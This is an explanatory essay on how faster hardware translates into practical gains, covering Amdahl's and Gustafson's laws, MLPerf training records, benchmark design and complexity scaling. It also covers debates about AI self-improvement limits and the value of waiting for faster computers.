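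This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument in 1967. Others wrote down the formula later, according to *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (Végh, 2017). Amdahl concluded that work on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much. Végh also explains that s is a share of the running time, not of the program's instructions, as is often assumed, so a few slow instructions can matter more than thousands of fast ones.

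Even a very small s matters on a large machine. For 10,000 processors to run at half their combined speed, s can be no more than about 0.01%. Among early supercomputers, Végh puts s, the share of time that the processors could not divide, at 6.3% for the Intel Delta and 0.2% for a Parsytec machine. The Delta's 512 processors reached only 3% of their combined speed on a standard test, equivalent to about 15 processors. The Parsytec's 400 processors reached 55%, equivalent to about 220.

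Amdahl's law also changes the shape of the trend. Suppose that 5% of the 11.6-day calculation never gets any faster, while the speed of everything else doubles every two years. The running time is then 22 hours in year 10 instead of 8.7, and it levels off just below 14 hours. The speedup is

20 / (1 + 19 × 2^(−t/2))

which is exactly the logistic S-curve, with a ceiling of 20 and a midpoint in year 8.5. The hardware improves exponentially throughout, but the program's speed follows an S-curve.

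Few real programs would face such a strict limit, because new processors usually run sequential steps somewhat faster too. The limit also applies only to a calculation of fixed size. The computer scientist John Gustafson replied to Amdahl that people with bigger machines usually run bigger problems. For a calculation that stays the same size, the formula gives an optimistic estimate of the speedup, because it assumes that the processors get equally long pieces of work, that there are as many pieces as processors, and that coordinating the work takes no time.

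### Waiting for memory and for other processors

Processors also have to wait for data. If a calculation moves Q bytes between memory and processor, and the memory delivers B bytes per second, the run takes at least Q/B seconds, however fast the arithmetic is. At best, the machine moves data and calculates at the same time, and the running time is the longer of W/S and Q/B.

Suppose the example calculation moves 10^14 bytes, and memory delivers 10^9 bytes per second in year 0. Memory speed doubles every four years, so its growth lags that of arithmetic speed by about as much as it does on Nvidia's chips. In year 0, moving the data takes 28 hours, which doesn't affect the running time because the arithmetic takes 11.6 days. By year 13 the two take equally long. After that the running time halves every four years instead of every two, and in year 40 the calculation takes 98 seconds instead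 of one.

Distance sets a harder limit, because light travels only about 30 centimeters in a nanosecond. No signal can cross a 100-meter computer hall in less than a third of a microsecond. If a program has a billion steps in sequence, and each needs a result from the far end of the hall, it takes at least five and a half minutes. Végh counts this travel time as part of the share of the work that can't be divided among processors. The travel time is negligible within a chip, where distances are millimeters. Faster chips can't shorten the time a signal takes to cross the hall, so engineers have to put the parts closer together or write programs that exchange data less often.

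Engineers can also hide communication time by having chips calculate while data are in transit, as NVIDIA does when it trains AI models on thousands of chips. This gets harder as more chips share a fixed calculation, because each chip has less work to do while it waits for data.

### Training times in MLPerf

*MLPerf Training*, a set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a computer system takes to train an AI model to a target quality. MLCommons publishes new results about twice a year. Using lower-precision numbers improves the score only if the model still reaches the target. This avoids a weakness of advertised FLOP/s, which rise with every cut in precision. However, the tests do not strictly fix W, because a better training method can reach the same quality with fewer operations.

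Times fell quickly from the start. BINUS's *AI Training Is Outpacing Moore's Law* (2022) reports that the best results were 6.8 to 11 times faster in June 2021 than in the early rounds. Denser transistors alone would have little more than doubled the speed. The rest of the gain came from software and the design of chips and whole systems.

Record times also fall because companies enter bigger systems, as the results for one large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, show:

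| Round | Blackwell chips | Time in minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | About 2,500 | About 27 | About 1,100 |
| November 2025 | 5,120 | 10 | 853 |
| June 2026 | 8,192 | 7.07 | 965 |

The first row gives the time of the fastest entry on Blackwell chips, calculated from NVIDIA's statement that the November 2025 result was 2.7 times as fast. Over the year, training became 3.8 times as fast, but the number of chips grew 3.3-fold, so total chip time fell by only about 14%. Between the last two rounds, it rose. Most of the speedup therefore came from using more chips at once, which does little to make training cheaper.

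In the latest round, from November 2026, the largest model was DeepSeek-V3. Several companies trained it on clusters of different sizes, so the results also show how well the work divides. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* and IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷* give these times for Google's Ironwood chips, Nvidia's GB300 and its successor, Vera Rubin:

| Chip | Number of chips | Time in minutes | Efficiency |
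|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin | 256 | 16.12 | 100% |
| Vera Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 97% |
| Ironwood | 2,048 | 5.03 | 100% |
| Ironwood | 4,096 | 2.62 | 96% |
| Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 | 74% |
| GB300 | 256 | 31.96 | 100% |
| GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 99.5% |
| GB300 | 8,192 | 1.53 | 65% |
| GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 58% |

Efficiency here is the speedup over the smallest cluster of the same chip, divided by the increase in the number of chips. Up to a few thousand chips, doubling the cluster nearly halves the time. Beyond that, the benefit of adding chips falls sharply. Going from 8,192 GB300s to 10,240 adds 25% more chips but only 11% more speed. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that the 10,240-chip cluster was the largest in the round. The GB300 comparison is rougher than the other two because Google Cloud ran the smallest cluster and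 Nvidia the largest.

The Ironwood results allow a simple test of Amdahl's law. If part of the run takes a fixed time and the rest divides perfectly among the chips, the first two times imply a fixed part of about 13 seconds. Amdahl's law then predicts 1.42 minutes for the run on 8,192 chips, but that run took 1.70 minutes, 17 seconds longer. The difference could arise because coordination takes more time on a larger cluster. Another possible cause is that large clusters tend to process more examples between updates to the model, which can increase the total number of examples needed.

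Software improved the DeepSeek-V3 record more than extra chips did. In June 2026 the best time was 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s. Five months later the same number of GB300s took 1.53 minutes, which is 32% faster. Hardwareluxx reports software gains of 20% to 85% on Nvidia's hardware, depending on the model, and says that companies now use AI coding agents to tune the low-level programs that run on the chips.

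The DeepSeek-V3 record also shows that extrapolating in a straight line can give impossible results. The record fell from 2.02 minutes to 1.38 in five months, or by about 0.13 minutes a month, and at that pace the training would take zero minutes in October 2027. An exponential through the same two points gives 0.94 minutes in April 2027 and 0.64 in September. Even that is probably too optimistic if companies rely on larger clusters, given how much efficiency they already lose at 10,000 chips.

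How much a new chip helps depends on the test, as Molero and colleagues warned. NVIDIA (2026) found that Vera Rubin was about twice as fast as the same number of GB300 chips on DeepSeek-V3, which cuts the running time by about half. On a recommendation system it was only 1.4 times as fast, which cuts the time by 29%.

### Why a fixed task ages

A benchmark needs a fixed task so that old and new results are comparable, but the task gradually stops resembling what people use computers for. MLCommons (2025) replaced its test based on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with Llama 3.1 405B because the newer model better represented the state of the art. By November 2026 MLCommons had also dropped Llama 3.1 405B, and the time series for that test on Blackwell chips covers only three rounds.

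*AI Model Growth Is Outrunning Hardware*, which relays an analysis by IEEE Spectrum, describes a repeating cycle in which a more demanding test pushes the record time up and better hardware then brings it down until the next test arrives. The latest replacement, DeepSeek-V3, doesn't fit this pattern well. It has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), against 405 billion for the Llama model, yet its first record was 2.02 minutes, compared with Llama's 7.07 in the same round. One likely reason is that DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text (MLCommons, 2026), while Llama uses all of its parameters. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to W.

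The tests are also much shorter than commercial training runs, which can last days or weeks even on large clusters. One test, which trains the small model GPT-OSS 20B, covers only a small part of the full training to keep costs down. Commercial runs don't get shorter as the benchmark times do, because developers keep making them bigger. W grows about fivefold a year for the largest language models, so machines have to become about five times as fast each year to finish in the same time.

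Eventually a fixed task becomes so quick that further speed hardly matters to the person waiting. In June 2026, a test that adapts a trained model to a new task took 24 seconds on 512 chips. In the example calculation, the first millionfold speedup cuts the wait from 11.6 days to one second. The next millionfold speedup saves less than a second, although it takes another 40 years of progress at the same rate.

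A fraction of a second does matter in some cases, such as a car's braking system or automated trading. It also matters when people repeat a short calculation many times. A company that runs a one-second calculation a million times a day needs 11.6 days of machine time each day, so it has to spread the work over at least 12 machines, or six if the running time is halved.

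## Calculations that fit within a time limit

A weather service has to finish tomorrow's forecast before tomorrow arrives. It therefore decides how long the calculation may run, then makes the forecast as detailed as its computer allows. The time stays the same and the work grows, so the formula for running time turns around:

W = S × T

T is now the time limit, and W is the number of operations that fit within it. With T constant, W is proportional to the speed S. In one day, the example machine that doubles in speed every two years performs 8.6 × 10^13 operations in year 0, 8.8 × 10^16 in year 20 and 9.1 × 10^19 in year 40.

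Each doubling of speed saves less time on a fixed calculation than the one before, but it adds more to the work that fits in a day. The doubling after year 40 adds about a million times as many daily operations as the doubling after year 0. Extending the limit from a day to a week allows seven times as much work, the same increase as almost six years of progress at this rate.

### Gustafson's law

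Amdahl's ceiling applies only while the calculation stays the same size. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, worked out the speedup when the calculation grows with the machine. People who simulate physical systems usually choose the fineness of the grid and the number of time steps so that the run takes an acceptable time.

Suppose a run on k processors lasts one unit of time and spends a share s′ of it on steps that the processors cannot divide. All k processors are busy for the rest, 1 − s′. A single processor would have to do their pieces one after another, which would take (1 − s′) × k. The speedup is therefore

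s′ + (1 − s′) × k = k − (k − 1) × s′

This is Gustafson's law. The speedup rises in a straight line as k grows, and it has no ceiling.

In the earlier example of a 20-hour run with one hour of work that processors can't share, 190 processors finish the same calculation 18 times as fast. If the user instead enlarges the problem until it fills 20 hours again, the machine does work that would take one processor 1 + 19 × 190 = 3,611 hours. That is 181 times what one processor could do in 20 hours.

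Gustafson's team at Sandia National Laboratories had measured speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors. The programs simulated stress in a beam, surface waves and an unstable fluid. Their sequential shares were 0.4% to 0.8%, and Amdahl's formula seems to limit such programs to speedups of about 110 to 200. The work won a $1,000 prize. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) describes newspaper and magazine stories suggesting that the team had disproved Amdahl's law.

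It had not, because the two laws define the sequential share differently. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that Gustafson measured it against the running time on the parallel machine, while Amdahl's formula uses the running time on one processor. Steps that take 0.8% of a run on 1,024 processors would take only about 0.0008% of the same run on one processor, because the rest would take much longer. With that share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 1,016.

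Gustafson's law is more useful than Amdahl's when the sequential part takes about as long for a big problem as for a small one. Gustafson found that this was true of starting the program, loading it and reading its data. If the sequential part grows in proportion to everything else, Amdahl's ceiling applies again. The problem must also be able to grow. For example, a company with 500 employees has 500 payslips to produce each month, however many processors it buys.

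### The one-minute benchmark

In 1990 Gustafson, Rover and two colleagues at Ames Laboratory applied the same reasoning to benchmarks. Their paper, *SLALOM*, compares the usual method to racing a tricycle against a jet over a set distance. The tricyclist may never finish a 100-mile race but will probably win one of 100 feet, so it makes more sense to ask how far each can go in an hour.

LINPACK, a popular test of fixed size, had already become too small for the fastest computers. It originally timed how long computers took to solve 100 linear equations, which the fastest Cray supercomputer of 1990 could do in less than 1/200 of a second. Versions with 300 and then 1,000 equations followed.

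SLALOM gives every machine one minute to calculate the lighting in a box with colored walls. The score is the number of patches into which the machine can divide the walls and still finish in time. A Macintosh IIcx scored 24 and an eight-processor Cray Y-MP scored 5,120. The Cray performed almost 900,000 times as many operations, but its score was only 213 times as high.

Runs on different numbers of the Cray's processors make the reason easy to see:

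| Processors | Operations in about a minute | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5 billion | 2,560 |
| 2 | 31.6 billion | 3,200 |
| 4 | 65.2 billion | 4,096 |
| 8 | 126 billion | 5,120 |

Using eight times as many processors got nearly eight times as much work done but only doubled the score. When there are many patches, most of the time is spent solving the equations that link them, and this work grows with the cube of the number of patches.

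SLALOM's designers hoped it would last several decades without fundamental change. Five years later, *HINT* (Gustafson and Snell, 1995) proposed a replacement and listed SLALOM's defects: a machine that calculated twice as many patches was not twice as powerful, the relation between patches and power had changed as programmers found better algorithms, and some machines ran out of memory before the minute was up. The replacement measures how quickly a computer narrows the gap between upper and lower bounds on the area under a curve. Gustafson and Snell chose a curve for which twice the accuracy takes twice the operations, so that a doubled score would mean doubled power.

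### From operations to problem size

Most people who buy computing want to solve bigger problems, and operations are only a means to that. If a problem of size n takes f(n) operations, the largest problem that fits is the largest n for which f(n) is no more than S × T. For the example machine and a limit of one day, the answers are:

| Operations for size n | Example | Largest n, year 0 | Largest n, year 20 | Change |
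|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | Add up n numbers | 8.6 × 10^13 | 8.8 × 10^16 | × 1,024 |
| n² | Compare every pair of n items | 9.3 million | 297 million | × 32 |
| n³ | Solve n linear equations | 44,000 | 446,000 | × 10 |
| 2^n | Try every subset of n items | 46 | 56 | + 10 |
| n! | Try every order of n items | 16 | 18 | + 2 |

The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The table counts one operation per step of each method and ignores constant multipliers, which would change the sizes but hardly affect the trends.

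In the first three rows the cost is a polynomial, n^k, and the largest problem is

n = (S × T)^(1/k)

If a machine's speed S grows exponentially, so does the kth root of S, but its doubling time is k times as long. When speed doubles every two years, the size of the largest problem the machine can solve within the time limit doubles every four years if the problem takes n² steps, and every six years if it takes n³. *NOVA* (2026) derives the same rule for AI systems that search for new knowledge. If the computing needed for D discoveries grows as D^α, then exponential growth in computing supports exponential growth in discoveries, at the growth rate of computing divided by α.

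When the cost is 2^n, taking logarithms gives

n = log₂(S × T) = 46.3 + t/2

The largest problem that fits within the time limit grows by one unit every two years, whatever its size. OpenDSA's *CS2 Software Design & Data Structures* gives the example of a machine that can handle a problem of size 13 in an hour, while a machine ten times as fast can handle size 16. If a different program with this kind of running time could handle size 1,000 on the first machine, it could handle size 1,003 on the faster one.

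Allowing more time helps just as little when a problem of size n takes 2^n operations. In a table from the University of Maryland, a machine that performs a billion operations per second can solve such a problem of size 30 in one second and size 55 in a year.

The more steeply a calculation's cost rises exponentially with problem size, the less a faster computer adds to the largest problem that fits within the time limit. Garey and Johnson's 1979 textbook on computational difficulty has a table of these effects, which Poole's *Understanding Time Complexity* reproduces. A thousandfold speedup adds about ten to the size of the largest problem if the cost is 2^n, and about six if it is 3^n.

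When the work grows as n!, the number of items that fit within the time limit keeps rising, but not in a straight line, because each extra item takes longer to add than the one before. Going from 16 items to 17 multiplies the work by 17, and the example machine takes about eight years to become that much faster. Going from 99 to 100 multiplies the work by 100, which takes about 13 years of improvement.

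These curves describe problem size, which may be a poor guide to value. In the 2^n row, for example, a gain of only ten units means that a machine searching for the key to a code can search through 1,024 times as many keys, because each key can be ten binary digits longer.

### Results in five fields

The number of positions a chess program has to consider grows exponentially with the number of moves it looks ahead. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, a program that looks four moves ahead has to consider 10,000 positions, and one that looks six moves ahead has to consider a million. Ten times the computing power therefore lets a program look one move further ahead.

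In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) examined the practical gains from extra computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Their chess data run from a 1957 program to the 2019 computer world championship, and their Go data start in 1990. For weather, they compared the computing power of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) with the errors in its temperature forecasts. For protein folding, they used entries in a regular competition to predict the shapes of proteins, and for oil exploration, they used BP's success in drilling exploratory offshore wells.

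| Field | Yearly growth in computing | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation in results explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 38% | 242 Elo rating points | 88% |
| Go | 95% | 246 Elo rating points | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | 51% | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Protein folding | 145% | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration | 70% | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

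In every field, a steady gain in results went with exponential growth in computing. Each gain of the same size took another tenfold increase.

In weather forecasting, computing power and resolution have grown exponentially, while accuracy has improved closer to linearly. NOAA's computing power has grown by about 0.18 orders of magnitude a year. Resolution grows more slowly because doubling it in all three dimensions takes eight times the computing. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which leads the field, reduced its grid spacing from 210 kilometers in 1979 to 9 kilometers in 2016, halving it about every eight years. NOAA's average error three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, or about 0.06 degrees a year. Given the growth in NOAA's computing power, this is about a third of a degree per order of magnitude.

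Some of the five results are weaker than others. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding but could extract computing figures for only five models, too few to estimate the growth rate precisely. They had planned to study four oil companies but kept only BP, because two of the others had too little data and Chevron's success rate jumped implausibly between 0 and 100%. The BP figure also leaves out a decline of 14 percentage points a year, which Thompson and colleagues attribute to the easiest sites running out. Success rates and 100-point scores also have a maximum, so neither can keep rising in a straight line for long.

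The percentages in the last column are also easy to overinterpret. As computing power grew, algorithms also improved, and so did the satellites used in weather forecasting. Two things that both rise over time will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields test the effect directly. For instance, NOAA's forecasters can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and check whether the forecast improves before they ask for a faster computer. Such tests are good evidence that computing helps, but they don't establish that it accounts for 88% of the progress in chess.

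A straight line on a logarithmic scale is also hard to tell from a very weak power law. Thompson and colleagues fitted power laws to the same data and found exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. With an exponent of 0.05, as in chess and Go, ten times the computing raises the rating by 12%, and doubling the rating would take about a million times the computing. Both kinds of curve fit the data reasonably well, and both imply that the next gain will need far more computing than the last. Elo ratings complicate the comparison because they are already logarithmic. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a straight line in Elo is a power law in the player's underlying strength.

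Users could afford these tenfold increases while the price of computing was falling rapidly. If the price stopped falling, each further third of a degree would cost ten times as much as the one before.

### The complexity objection

Some writers have concluded that hard problems will reduce the effect of faster hardware, including hardware that runs AI. *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, by the novelist Ramez Naam, makes this argument against a "hard takeoff", in which AI systems design better AI systems in less and less time. Its main example is computational chemistry. Chemists have trillions of times more computing per dollar than in the 1950s, but they still can't calculate the exact behavior of anything with more than a few electrons. Even their fastest approximations take time proportional to the square of the size of the problem.

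Suppose that designing intelligence also has a cost of n². By Naam's calculation, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor about 1.41 times as intelligent as itself, since 1.41 is the square root of 2. That successor could manage a further gain of 19%, the next one less, and so on. The gains multiply to

2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2

so intelligence never rises by more than another factor of two. A 2018 blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, reaches a milder conclusion from the example of chess. If a machine's rate of self-improvement is proportional only to the logarithm of its intelligence, then its intelligence grows roughly as t × log t, barely faster than a straight line.

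In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern breaks the objection into steps and disputes most of them. The first step is that important problems are so hard that nobody can solve large versions of them. This is true of exact methods that have to work in every possible case, but people often don't need that much. One example is the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Trying every order takes n! steps for n cities, so the example machine could manage 16 cities in a day. With better methods, people have found the exact answer for up to 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

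Engineers can also change the problem. If a warehouse robot navigates worse than a person, it can follow lines or barcodes on the floor instead. In a much bigger example from weather forecasting, ECMWF (2025) began running an AI system in February 2025 that forecasts from patterns in past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. It beats the best physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. As a rough comparison, on NOAA's historical trend, cutting a three-degree error by 20% would take about 60 times as much computing. ECMWF still uses physics-based methods to produce the starting conditions for its AI forecasts.

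Gwern also argues that complexity theory ignores constant factors. Careful programming and specialized chips can make the same method hundreds or thousands of times faster, and an AI could use more computers, which Naam's calculation leaves out. How much this helps depends on how quickly the computation required grows with the size of the problem, n. If it grows as n², a thousand times the computing makes it possible to solve a problem about 32 times as large. But if it grows as 2^n, and an approximate answer isn't good enough, the same increase adds only about ten to n.

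Finally, Gwern replies that small gains can matter a great deal, especially in competition, where a horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. In 2016 the top chess program had a rating of about 3,358, compared with a peak of 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. Gwern calculates that the program would win about 94% of games against Carlsen and 99.8% of five-game matches. On the trend that Thompson and colleagues found, gaining that many rating points takes about 90 times as much computing. At the historical rate of growth in computing, that takes 14 years, so a program whose rating rises linearly can go from an even contest to near-certain victory in that time.

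This works less well outside competition. A forecast that is a third of a degree more accurate is useful, but it doesn't make less accurate forecasts obsolete.

Gwern's examples refute the general claim that computational complexity keeps AI from having large effects. They don't show how hard it is to design a better AI, which Naam's calculation depends on. Naam chose n² for this difficulty by analogy with chemistry, and a value closer to n would give a very different result. Gwern concludes that setting limits on AI this way would require a much more detailed analysis, from algorithms to performance on actual tasks.

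### When it pays to wait

If a calculation takes several years rather than a day, much faster machines will come on sale before it finishes. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (December 1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and three colleagues at the University of Arizona asked whether waiting to buy a faster machine could finish such a calculation sooner. They assumed a fixed budget and a doubling of speed per dollar every 18 months.

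Let N be the number of months that the calculation would take on a machine bought today. After a wait of s months, the same money buys a machine 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the total time is

s + N × 2^(−s/18)

The first term rises by one month for every month of waiting, while the second falls, quickly at first and then more slowly. The total is smallest when one more month of waiting saves exactly one month of calculation. Setting the derivative to zero gives

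s = 26 × ln(N / 26)

where 26 months is 18 / ln 2, the time in which speed grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72. If N is less than 26, the best s is negative, which means that the calculation should start at once. If N is more than 26, waiting finishes sooner:

| Time on today's machine | Best wait | Calculation after the wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | None | 24 months | 24 months |
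| 41 months | 12 months | 26 months | 38 months |
| 60 months | 22 months | 26 months | 48 months |
| 120 months | 40 months | 26 months | 66 months |

However big the problem is, the best plan is to wait until computers are fast enough to solve it in 26 months. For a ten-year problem, this saves four and a half years. For a 41-month problem, it saves only about three months, although the researchers also have the first year free. They can wait somewhat longer than that and still finish no later than if they had started at once. Gottbrath and colleagues note that with a 40-month problem, someone could spend two years at the beach, buy a new computer and finish at about the same time as a colleague who started immediately.

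The threshold is always 1.44 times the doubling time. For the example machine, it is 35 months. At the 11% yearly fall in cost that Coyle and Hampton found for ordinary processors in 2015–2022, the threshold is more than eight and a half years, even for work that divides into many tasks. Few people would plan a calculation that long, so waiting is no longer worthwhile for most people.

The argument also assumes that the researchers buy one machine and keep it until the calculation ends. If they can save their progress and rent a newer machine every month for the same monthly fee, starting immediately is always best, since every month of work counts. Waiting also relies on the trend continuing. *Simulations* (2012), a guide to the pitfalls of computer simulation, makes a similar calculation but warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

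A fixed deadline gives almost the same rule. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* considers developers who want to train the best AI model they can by a certain date. If they start too early they are stuck with old hardware, and if they start too late they have little time to use the new. Suppose price-performance grows in proportion to e^(gt) and the run lasts L years. Moving the start later by a short time d multiplies the speed by about 1 + g × d but cuts a fraction d/L from the run. The two effects balance when

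L = 1 / g

With g at 0.281, or growth of 32% a year, the best length for a run is about three and a half years. Developers' budgets were also growing, so those who wait to start can spend more. *The Longest Training Run* puts the combined growth rate at 1.31, which shortens the best length to about nine months.

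## Useful programs that run at practical speed

The practical-program count measures progress by how many useful programs have become fast enough, or cheap enough, to be worth running. A program that needs W operations joins the count once

W ≤ S × T

where S is the machine's speed and T is the longest that a user will wait for the result. If money is the constraint, the condition is W ≤ M × P, where M is the most the user will pay for a run and P is the number of operations that a dollar buys.

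The count depends only on whether each program runs within its time limit. If the limit is ten seconds, cutting a program's running time from an hour to 11 seconds doesn't change the count. Cutting it from 11 seconds to nine adds one program, and further speedups have no effect.

### How long people will wait

The best-known estimates of how long people will wait come from *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (Miller, 1968). Miller, a behavioral scientist at IBM, listed 17 kinds of exchange between a person and a computer and suggested an acceptable delay for each. A key press should produce a visible result within 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and a routine request should get a reply within two seconds. Loading a program can take 15 seconds, or even a minute, because users can arrange their notes in the meantime.

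Miller based these limits on short-term memory. People solving a problem have to keep its pieces in mind, and they forget some of them while they wait. A delay does less harm just after they finish a step, such as finding a phone number, than in the middle of one. Miller also argued that efficiency drops suddenly at certain delays instead of declining steadily. For some tasks, a ten-second wait may be no better than a five-minute one, because the user's attention has already moved elsewhere. If so, it is reasonable to model the limit as a sharp cutoff. Miller expected people with slow systems to leave many questions unasked, so a program that is too slow may go unused.

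The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen later popularized three limits: 0.1 seconds for a response to feel instantaneous, one second to avoid interrupting the user's train of thought, and ten seconds to keep the user's attention. The evidence for these exact numbers is thin. Miller called the 1968 figures "best calculated guesses" and wanted researchers to test them on skilled people doing real work. An article on Web Performance Calendar, a site about website speed, criticizes Nielsen for presenting the limits as facts without any experiments.

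Shneiderman reviewed early experiments on response time in *Response Time and Display Rate in Human Performance with Computers* and concluded that frequent users generally prefer responses in under a second, which is stricter than Miller's two seconds. In a 2017 study of people using a mouse, discussed in another article on Web Performance Calendar, the shortest delay that people noticed ranged from 34 to 137 milliseconds and averaged 65. The top of that range is about four times the bottom, and the example machine becomes four times as fast in four years, since its speed doubles every two.

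Nielsen argues on UX Tigers that the shortest response-time limits stay constant because the human brain doesn't change. Longer limits depend on the use, so the same calculation can become practical for different uses in different years. On the example machine, a calculation of 10^13 operations takes 2.8 hours in year 0, which is fast enough for an overnight report. It takes ten seconds in year 20, which a user might wait for, and 0.1 seconds in year 33, which is fast enough to respond to every mouse movement.

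### The cost distribution

How quickly the count rises depends on how many useful programs there are at each level of computation. Suppose ten programs need between 10^9 and 10^10 operations, ten more need between 10^10 and 10^11, and so on up to 10^18, for a total of 90. Suppose also that users will wait ten seconds for any of them.

In year 0 the example machine performs 10^10 operations in ten seconds, enough for ten programs. In year 20 it performs about 10^13, enough for 40. The count is

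N = 10 × log₁₀(S × T / 10^9) = 10 + 1.5t

because the logarithm of the speed rises by 0.15 a year. The machine becomes a thousand times as fast in 20 years, while the count rises in a straight line, by 1.5 programs a year. The line ends in year 53, when the last of the 90 programs becomes practical.

If the limit were one second instead of ten, each program would become practical 6.6 years later. The count would be ten lower at any given date but rise at the same rate. Weak evidence about waiting times therefore makes the level of the count uncertain but has little effect on its trend.

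An even spread over orders of magnitude, which some forecasters also assume for the computing that advanced AI will need, is only one possibility. As long as speed grows exponentially, the machine moves up through the orders of magnitude at a constant pace, one every 6.6 years, and the count rises by however many programs it finds in each. These are the results for four cost distributions:

| Year | Even spread | Square root of budget | Bell curve | Three clusters |
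|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 25 | 57 | 8 | 30 |
| 20 | 40 | 320 | 33 | 30 |
| 30 | 55 | 1,810 | 68 | 60 |
| 40 | 70 | 10,240 | 86 | 60 |
| 50 | 85 | 57,926 | 90 | 90 |

In the square-root column, the count is proportional to the square root of the number of operations that fit within the limit. This happens if each order of magnitude contains about 3.2 times as many programs as the one below it. The count then doubles every four years, as does the size of the largest n² problem that fits within a time limit.

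The bell curve has 90 programs centered on 10^13.5 operations, with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. One reason to expect this shape is that the number of operations a program needs is often the product of several factors, such as the amount of data, the steps per item and the number of repetitions. Products of many independent factors tend to form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The number of programs that run at practical speed then follows an S-curve. Growth looks roughly exponential for the first 20 years and linear around the midpoint, year 23.

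In the last column, the programs come in groups of 30 that need 10^11, 10^14 and 10^17 operations. The number of practical programs jumps in years 7, 27 and 47. Between jumps, the hardware improves a thousandfold but no new programs become practical. Such groups can arise because many programs work with the same kind of data. Once a machine can handle video smoothly, for example, video calls and video editing may both become practical at about the same time.

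Nobody seems to have measured the cost distribution for software as a whole, so the arguments for a particular shape are mostly indirect.

### Claasen's law

In the late 1990s Theo Claasen, chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors, proposed that usefulness is the logarithm of technology, to explain why people coped so easily with exponential growth. Elektor's *How can a society survive twenty-five years of exponential technology growth?* begins the argument by comparing information technology with transport. A horse cart takes a day to cover 30 kilometers, an early car takes an hour and a supersonic plane takes a minute. Transport took centuries to improve about a thousandfold, while information technology improved as much in 10 to 15 years. Claasen argued that people experience the increase in usefulness, which is linear.

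The formula is

usefulness = a × log(technology) + b

where a and b are constants. If usefulness means the number of practical programs, this is exactly the even-spread case. Claasen's law therefore follows from a cost distribution with the same number of useful programs in each order of magnitude, although Claasen argued from people's perceptions.

The fact that society coped is weak evidence, because people might also cope if they adopt new technology slowly, however useful it is. Thompson and colleagues' results on chess and weather forecasting are better evidence, since each tenfold increase in computing brought roughly the same gain. But those results measure quality within one application and are little guide to how many applications there are.

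The law also can't be used to calculate how many times as useful a computer has become, because the answer depends on the unit of memory, which shouldn't matter. In megabytes, 128 is 2^7 and 256 is 2^8, so doubling a computer's memory from 128 to 256 megabytes seems to make it one-seventh more useful. Doubling its usefulness would take 2^14 megabytes, or 16 gigabytes. In kilobytes, the same two amounts are 2^17 and 2^18, so the gain is only one-seventeenth, and doubling the usefulness would take 16 terabytes. The law's only meaningful prediction is that every doubling of memory adds the same amount of usefulness.

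*Classen's law* (2009), a blog post that misspells the name, uses the law to argue against a technological singularity, or explosively fast progress. According to the post, usefulness would grow exponentially only if technology grew double exponentially, which seems unlikely given how hard it has been to sustain Moore's law. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends entirely on the law's logarithm. If the count is instead proportional to the square root of the budget, ordinary exponential growth in speed is enough for usefulness to grow exponentially.

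### The law of logarithmic returns

A similar formula comes from work on how to prioritize research. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, considered fields with many different one-off problems and argued that

B = k × log R + constant

where R is the total resources invested, B is the total benefit and k is a constant. Every doubling of the total investment brings about the same additional benefit. If resources grow exponentially, benefits rise in a straight line.

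Cotton-Barratt assumes that the resources needed to solve problems range over several orders of magnitude and that the benefits vary less widely. For example, suppose a field has 100 problems with equal benefits, where the first takes one unit of resources to solve and each later one takes 5% more than the one before. Solving the first n problems takes 20 × (1.05^n − 1) units in total. Researchers can solve 71 problems with 640 units, 85 with 1,280, and 99 with 2,560. Each of these doublings adds 14 problems, and about 2,600 units are enough to solve all 100.

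Research differs from computing in that a research budget has to cover the combined cost of all the problems, while a computer that can run one program in ten seconds can also run every program that needs less computation. This barely changes the result, because the most expensive problems account for most of the combined cost.

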